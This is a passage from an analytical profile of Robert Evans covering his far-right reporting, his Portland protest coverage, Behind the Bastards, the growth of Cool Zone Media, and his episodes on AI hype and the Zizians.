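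The Informant's *The boogaloo cases* called this the most thorough and nuanced look at the movement. As protests over Floyd's death spread, Evans documented on Twitter how boogaloo groups on Facebook were promoting them as the start of the war, according to extremism researchers at Middlebury. The violence he and Wilson had warned about followed within weeks. *The Evolution of the Boogaloo Movement*, a study from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, lists attacks in California and a plot in Nevada against a racial-justice protest. The Nevada case shows that sympathy for Black victims of the police was far from universal in the movement.

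### Does explaining extremism spread it?

Phillips agreed with Evans that the Christchurch manifesto was a trap, but she wanted journalists to stay much further away from it. In Pacific Standard's *Does the Media Need to Report on Extremist Manifestos?*, she doubted that the average American needed to know about 8chan to understand white-supremacist violence. Users of such boards perform for each other, each trying to outdo the last. News coverage enlarges the audience, so even an article explaining the jokes can make the next attack more attractive. She preferred stories about how platforms profit from hate and fail to moderate it.

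Donovan and her colleague danah boyd had argued for "strategic silence", a policy of denying attention to people who commit or post outrages to get it. When Columbia Journalism Review asked Evans about this in March 2019, he said the manifesto was "not dangerous to the average reader", because the people it would influence most were already in the dark corners of the internet and knew about it. He would not have published it whole or without context, but he thought readers should learn what had radicalised the killer.

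He added that silence was harmful. Platforms had nearly erased ISIS from the open web because politicians and activists demanded it, and he believed the same companies had been able to ignore far-right terrorism because it got little coverage. Emily Bell, who interviewed him, found another problem with silence when she searched government-friendly media in Russia, Hungary and the Philippines. Most of their reports left out the gunman's motives or kept them vague, which suited leaders who were themselves hostile to Muslims.

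Evans's reply is weakest where it separates average readers from people already in the dark corners of the internet. His own study of 75 activists was about people who had moved from the first group to the second. He also noted that the El Paso gunman's Twitter account, abandoned in 2017, looked like that of a fairly normal Trump supporter, yet two years later the man was citing the Christchurch manifesto.

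GNET (2020) found evidence about the boogaloo movement that gives some support to Phillips's side. News sites and journalists produced more of the Twitter content about the movement in 2020 than its members did, so reporters were largely responsible for making the word "boogaloo" familiar on Twitter. This is a measure of publicity, not of recruitment, which happened mainly on Facebook.

There is wider agreement about the manifestos themselves. Galloway and Perry (2026), in *Why We Don’t Share Extremist Manifestos*, criticised a Canadian media website for distributing one after a shooting in Montreal. Evans's practice in 2019 would have satisfied their objection, because he summarised, quoted selectively, and cropped the gunman's words out of a picture before printing it. The remaining dispute is over articles like his that explain the manifestos, and nobody has measured whether these recruit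 more people than they warn.

### Portland in 2020

Evans started filming the George Floyd protests in Portland in late May 2020 and went out nearly every night that summer, wearing body armour and a helmet painted with the word "PRESS". In July, video of federal agents seizing activists and driving them away in rented vans brought national attention. Evans explained the preceding six weeks of escalation in Bellingcat's *What You Need To Know About The Battle of Portland* (2020). Talking Points Memo's *A Recommendation* called the article "vivid and dispassionate while also being clearly engaged."

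Reporters at Newsy, a video news service, reviewed Bellingcat's footage and counted more than 50 uses of tear gas by federal agents in three weeks (Scripps News, *Tear Gas Use Was Limited In Portland. Then Federal Agents Showed Up*). The true number may be higher, since they could count only what was filmed.

In July Evans also joined a class action against the city, with the freelance journalist Bea Lake and Sadie Oliver-Grey, who worked in housing services. According to the complaint, police had threatened him with arrest, shoved him repeatedly, sprayed him and hit him in the foot with a tear-gas grenade. The plaintiffs asked the court to declare that they had been within their rights and to order the police to stop using unlawful force and making unlawful arrests. They did not ask for money. It is unclear how the case ended.

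On 22 August more than 100 far-right demonstrators, including members of the Proud Boys, held a pro-police rally outside the Justice Center, and hundreds of people came to oppose them. A man with a baton attacked Evans while he was filming and broke bones in his hand, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. His podcast series *Uprising: A Guide from Portland* (2021) covers the first hundred days of protest, including police violence and the networks Portlanders used to feed and look after one another.

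### Journalism as activism

"I see journalism as a kind of activism," Evans told Mary Steffenhagen for her Strange Matters profile. She describes him as an open antifascist who fights by recording and investigating rather than by holding signs or yelling at police. He came close to yelling at police on at least one night in July 2020. Mayor Ted Wheeler, who was also the city's police commissioner, had joined the crowd, and Evans shouted "How do you like it, Ted?" at him as he choked on federal tear gas.

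A reporter who berates the mayor and sues the city becomes part of the story he is covering, and viewers who don't share his politics have reason to wonder what he chose not to film. Strong convictions can also affect how a reporter reads evidence. Bellingcat's 2018 article on fascists and the police disputed a police statement that officers had used flash-bangs only after protesters threw things. It cited a video in which nobody throws anything before the first bang, about eight seconds in. The video is useful evidence, but eight seconds of footage showing part of a crowd can't rule out an earlier throw or one outside the frame.

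Steffenhagen's defence is that conventional reporters also have a position but hide it. They favour whoever holds power by treating official accounts as neutral, and some had profiled fascists as interesting neighbours. Meanwhile, openly antifascist reporters were doing work that shrinking local papers had given up, such as attending council meetings and requesting police records. When a Washington Post article described Portland as free of violence after the federal agents withdrew, Evans livestreamed late into the night to show local police using force.

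His approach is easiest to defend when he published the raw material. Newsy's reporters could count tear-gas canisters in his footage whether or not they shared his opinion of the police. It is harder to defend when the audience must trust his choice of what to include or his reading of somebody's motives. Steffenhagen, who admires him, was uneasy about how readily people on the left trust charismatic figures with confident answers.

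By the time the profile appeared in 2022, Evans had given up both street reporting and his Bellingcat articles on disinformation. He said he had stopped because he doubted the work's effect, not because of the danger. For a while he had felt that his work was hurting bad people, but now that larger outlets also covered the far right, exposure seemed to make fascists look normal, and he said he "had lost the ability to be kinetic". He wanted to offer people comfort instead, a change that Steffenhagen connects with the founding of Cool Zone Media.

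He was more positive about Portland. In *How Portland Stopped the Proud Boys*, an essay for New Lines magazine, he gave part of the credit to diligent research, along with nonviolent organising and the authorities' eventual willingness to enforce the law against right-wing agitators.

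## How did Behind the Bastards grow into Cool Zone Media?

Behind the Bastards began in the spring of 2018, while Evans was also reporting on the far right. Cool Zone Media's entry in the podcast directory Podengine dates the feed to 18 April, about four months after the layoffs at Cracked. That September, iHeartMedia, the largest radio company in the United States, agreed to buy Stuff Media, an Atlanta company that made the HowStuffWorks podcasts. Ho (2018) cited a reported price of $55 million on the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's radio blog, but iHeartMedia did not confirm it.

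The feed is five months older than that deal, so the show may have begun at HowStuffWorks and come to iHeartMedia with the purchase, but the dates don't prove this. iHeartMedia (2018) named several of Stuff Media's podcasts when it announced the deal, but not this one, and it already had more than 750 original shows.

### How Evans makes an episode

For Behind the Bastards, Evans researches somebody who did great harm, writes a script of many thousands of words and reads it to a guest who has not seen it, according to Steffenhagen's profile in Strange Matters. He usually opens by shouting a greeting based on the week's subject. He plugs Doritos or Mexican drug cartels for free instead of his sponsors. When he tells people to commit crimes, his producer, Sophie Lichterman, quickly adds that he means it hypothetically.

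The early subjects were mostly obvious ones, such as Hitler, Stalin and Osama bin Laden. The ninth was Leopold II of Belgium, the subject of the book that had angered Evans at 19. Evans later turned to the businessman Charles Koch, to rulers friendly with the United States and to American policing. He especially likes covering swindlers, including a doctor who implanted goat testicles in his patients.

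After a six-part series on Henry Kissinger, Erie Reader's *Podcast Picks* found that Evans carried the show, with clips and plenty of sources, while his guests mostly supplied "color commentary". Horne's *Behind the Bastards, with Robert Evans* describes a twice-weekly programme. Many subjects fill two episodes, so Evans needs roughly one new subject a week. That leaves him little time for archives, and he has to rely heavily on other people's books and articles.

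### The sources of one episode

*Part One* (2024) of the two-part Behind the Bastards episode "Tech Bros Have Built A Cult Around AI" was released on 30 January. In it, Evans argues to the comedian Ify Nwadiwe that enthusiasm for artificial intelligence has taken on features of a cult.

Evans's account of what a cult is comes largely from a 2021 New Yorker essay by Zoe Heller, whom he credits on air. He draws on the essay when he cites the psychologist Robert Lifton on "voluntary self-surrender" and the novelist Haruki Murakami on members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. He also takes from it the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski's finding that fishermen in the Trobriand Islands performed more magic the farther out they sailed. Listeners are hearing Heller's selection from the three writers' work, but may come away thinking that three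 authorities support him.

Evans uses original documents to present the beliefs of AI enthusiasts. He reads from the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths and that causing them was a form of murder. *Part One*, the episode's page on the British audio service Global Player, lists the manifesto among the sources.

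Evans then compares Andreessen with the Church of Scientology, whose "fair game" doctrine allowed members to injure people who got in its way. He admits that Andreessen proposed nothing similar and wrote that no people were his enemies. But he says it isn't hard to imagine some readers adopting a similar doctrine, since most people think murderers deserve punishment. This is a prediction, so no source could support it.

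Evans also drew on his recent reporting from the Consumer Electronics Show (CES), the technology industry's annual fair in Las Vegas, where an Adobe vice-president said the biggest risk of generative AI was not using it. Evans sees this as a cult recruiter's tactic of making people afraid of being left behind. It is also an ordinary sales pitch, and he says himself that many executives were chasing investment. His case is stronger for writers who say AI will carry consciousness to the stars than for people selling software.

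He was less careful with numbers. He repeated a forecast by the head of Reality Defender that voice-cloning fraud would reach half a trillion dollars that year, without pointing out that the company's business is detecting fakes and that it gains from the alarm. When Nwadiwe said that OpenAI had quietly dropped a ban on using ChatGPT for weapons, Evans agreed at once, and neither man named a source. The guest talks without notes, so Evans's research covers only what Evans himself says.

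### A civil war, then a daily show

In the spring of 2019 Evans released It Could Happen Here, a weekly series of about ten episodes on how a second American civil war might start. It mixed speculative fiction with his research on far-right networks. According to iHeartMedia (2021), the title came from people in ruined Ukrainian cities who kept telling him they had never thought it could happen there. The iHeartMedia account is publicity, but it adds some support to his statement that he reported from Ukraine in person.

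In 2022, Steffenhagen thought the series looked more prescient than ever. In her summary, an uprising, a crisis such as a pandemic, or a president who refused to leave office would be enough to start a civil war. By January 2021 the United States had been through the first two and come close to the third, and civil war did not follow. Evans had identified real strains in the country, but he overestimated how easily they would lead to war.

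His novel, *After the Revolution*, is set about twenty years after the United States collapses. Its three main characters live through the rise of a Christian theocracy in a Texas at war. Evans released it as a serial podcast in 2021, and the anarchist publisher AK Press brought out the book in 2022.

It Could Happen Here returned as a daily programme on 16 August 2021. iHeartMedia promised a focus on climate change and a "roadmap to survival", and Evans called the show "as much about hope as it is about collapse". It soon covered far more than the climate. The show needed more presenters to release about five episodes a week, and Evans shared the work with reporters such as Garrison Davis, Mia Wong and James Stout.

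### The launch of the network

The first daily episode was also the first release from Cool Zone Media. Evans became head of content, and Lichterman, until then an executive producer in iHeartMedia's podcast division, became head of creative. Cool Zone Media takes its name from "the Cool Zone", a phrase popular in 2020 for periods of history when anything seems possible, good or bad. Evans said people were living through "the collapse of the known and the birth of a new unknown".

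iHeartMedia spoke of a dozen podcasts but listed eleven, and most of them already existed. Evans hosted nine, including *The Women's War* and *Uprising*. The other two were Hood Politics, in which the rapper Jason Petty, known as Propaganda, explains politics through life in a poor city neighbourhood, and Jake Hanrahan's series on the QAnon conspiracy theory. The main new production was *Assault on America*, an investigation of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, which Evans made with the British company Novel.

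By the network's fifth anniversary, iHeartMedia (2026) listed eight current shows, of which only Behind the Bastards and It Could Happen Here had started as Evans's own. The newest was Natural Causes, Stout's programme about public lands and farming. Network staff had also reported from Myanmar, Syria and the Darién Gap, the jungle that migrants cross between Colombia and Panama. Lichterman was now managing executive producer.

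iHeartMedia announced the network and distributes its podcasts. Neither of its announcements explains who owns Cool Zone Media or how the two companies divide the advertising income.

### 750 million downloads

In August 2021, iHeartMedia reported more than 100 million downloads for Evans's podcasts. Five years later, it reported more than 750 million for the whole Cool Zone Media network, across 27 podcasts and more than 4,450 episodes. It is unclear whether the later total includes the earlier one.

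Even so, monthly downloads clearly rose. Evans's shows had averaged about 2.5 million a month since 2018, while the network averaged between 11 and 12.5 million. Much of that increase came from publishing more, as the network released 4,450 episodes in five years, or over 70 a month. Episodes averaged about 170,000 downloads, though the flagship probably had many more and the small shows far fewer.

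A download means that a server sent an episode to someone's device. Podcast apps can fetch new episodes automatically, so a downloaded episode may go unplayed. A fan who downloads every episode of the daily show and of Behind the Bastards adds about 30 downloads a month, so the network's monthly total could come from some 400,000 devoted fans or from several million occasional listeners. Evans said in 2026 that the network reached "millions of people every month", which may be true, but the download figures can't confirm it.

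Cool Zone Media is big but not exceptional by its distributor's standards. By 2018, after ten years, Stuff You Should Know alone had passed 500 million downloads, and Stuff Media's roughly 30 brands were together getting 61 million downloads and streams a month.

iHeartMedia signed a deal with Netflix in December 2025, and Behind the Bastards began streaming there the next month. Netflix's *Behind the Bastards* (2026) lists the show as a video podcast starring Evans and Lichterman, with episodes numbered up to 80.

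### An anarchist in charge

Steffenhagen asked in Strange Matters what it meant for Evans, who sums up his outlook as "maybe leaders are a bad idea," to become a leader. The question is sharper because his distributor, iHeartMedia, owned more than 860 radio stations in 2021 and sold advertising across all of them.

She found his answer in an episode called "The Bastard Manifesto", where Evans argued that hierarchy was "more like a virus" than the natural order of things. He said people could not defeat fascism by voting for the right person and had to fight their own authoritarian impulses every day.

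This is advice for individuals, and it leaves the question about his job open. A manager can watch his own impulses and still decide alone which programmes to make and whom to hire. Most of the network's current shows belong to other people, which is better evidence for Evans, although it is easier to share airtime than authority. His jokes about sponsors show only that iHeartMedia will tolerate teasing of its advertisers, and a long investigation of one of them would be a much harder test.

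The other criticism came from a listener. Several fans on Reddit said Behind the Bastards had made them anarchists or more open to gun ownership. One was troubled by this, and wondered whether he was really immune to people like the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones if a former comedy writer "who I never personally fact check" could persuade him.

These are people's own accounts, like the conversion stories Evans collected from fascists, and some of the fans were already moving left because of Trump. The worry is still reasonable. Evans names many of his sources aloud, so listeners can check him, and in the AI episode he stopped to correct his own pronunciation and called himself "a hack and a fraud". But few people will look up an essay after an hour of jokes, and a host who makes fun of his own mistakes may seem more trustworthy.

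### AI and the rationalists

Evans adapted the AI episodes from an article he wrote for Rolling Stone in early 2024. He accepted that AI had good uses, such as recognising some cancers, but did not expect it to revolutionise medicine. He thought chatbots mainly made it harder to reach a person. He was judging the systems of January 2024, and AI has become far more capable since. His objections to fraud, biased decisions and the use of artists' work without payment don't depend on the systems being weak.

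His tone had not softened two years later. The summary of It Could Happen Here's *Inside Our AI Future* (2026) describes CES that January as "drunk on AI optimism". Netflix carries a two-part Behind the Bastards story from the same year, "How AI Chatbots Became Cult Leaders". The network also distributes Better Offline, in which Ed Zitron criticises AI companies and the rest of the technology industry. Evans was a guest on 7 January 2025, when Better Offline (2025) broadcast from a Las Vegas hotel during CES.

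In March 2025 Evans released four episodes on the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists linked to six violent deaths. Anthea's *A Podcast of Very Low Probability* dates the series to 12–21 March. The group grew out of the rationalist community, which formed around essays by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on how to think more clearly. In the episode titles, Evans blames "Harry Potter Fanfic", a reference to a long story by Yudkowsky that many rationalists had read.

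The episodes themselves were more careful, according to *rationalism and ea on the behind the bastards podcast*, a post on a forum for effective altruism, a related movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The post describes the series as about as fair as outside reporting could be, because Evans had read so much of the original material. Evans also stressed that rationalism was not itself a cult, though it could prepare people to join one.

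In August 2025, Brennan, a rationalist, published an explanation of such groups, *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, which doesn't mention Evans. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with them and wrote that newcomers often wanted an authority to perfect them and give them a role, which is close to what Evans had taken from Lifton and Murakami. But Brennan attributed the Zizians' violence mainly to their belief in an obscure theory of decision-making, under which they should always escalate when threatened. One man accused of a killing seems to have had little contact with the group's leader beyond reading her blog, so a leader's personal control cannot explain everything. One interviewee suspected that rationalists were no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional", which is a fair caution about any programme that chooses its subjects for being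 strange.
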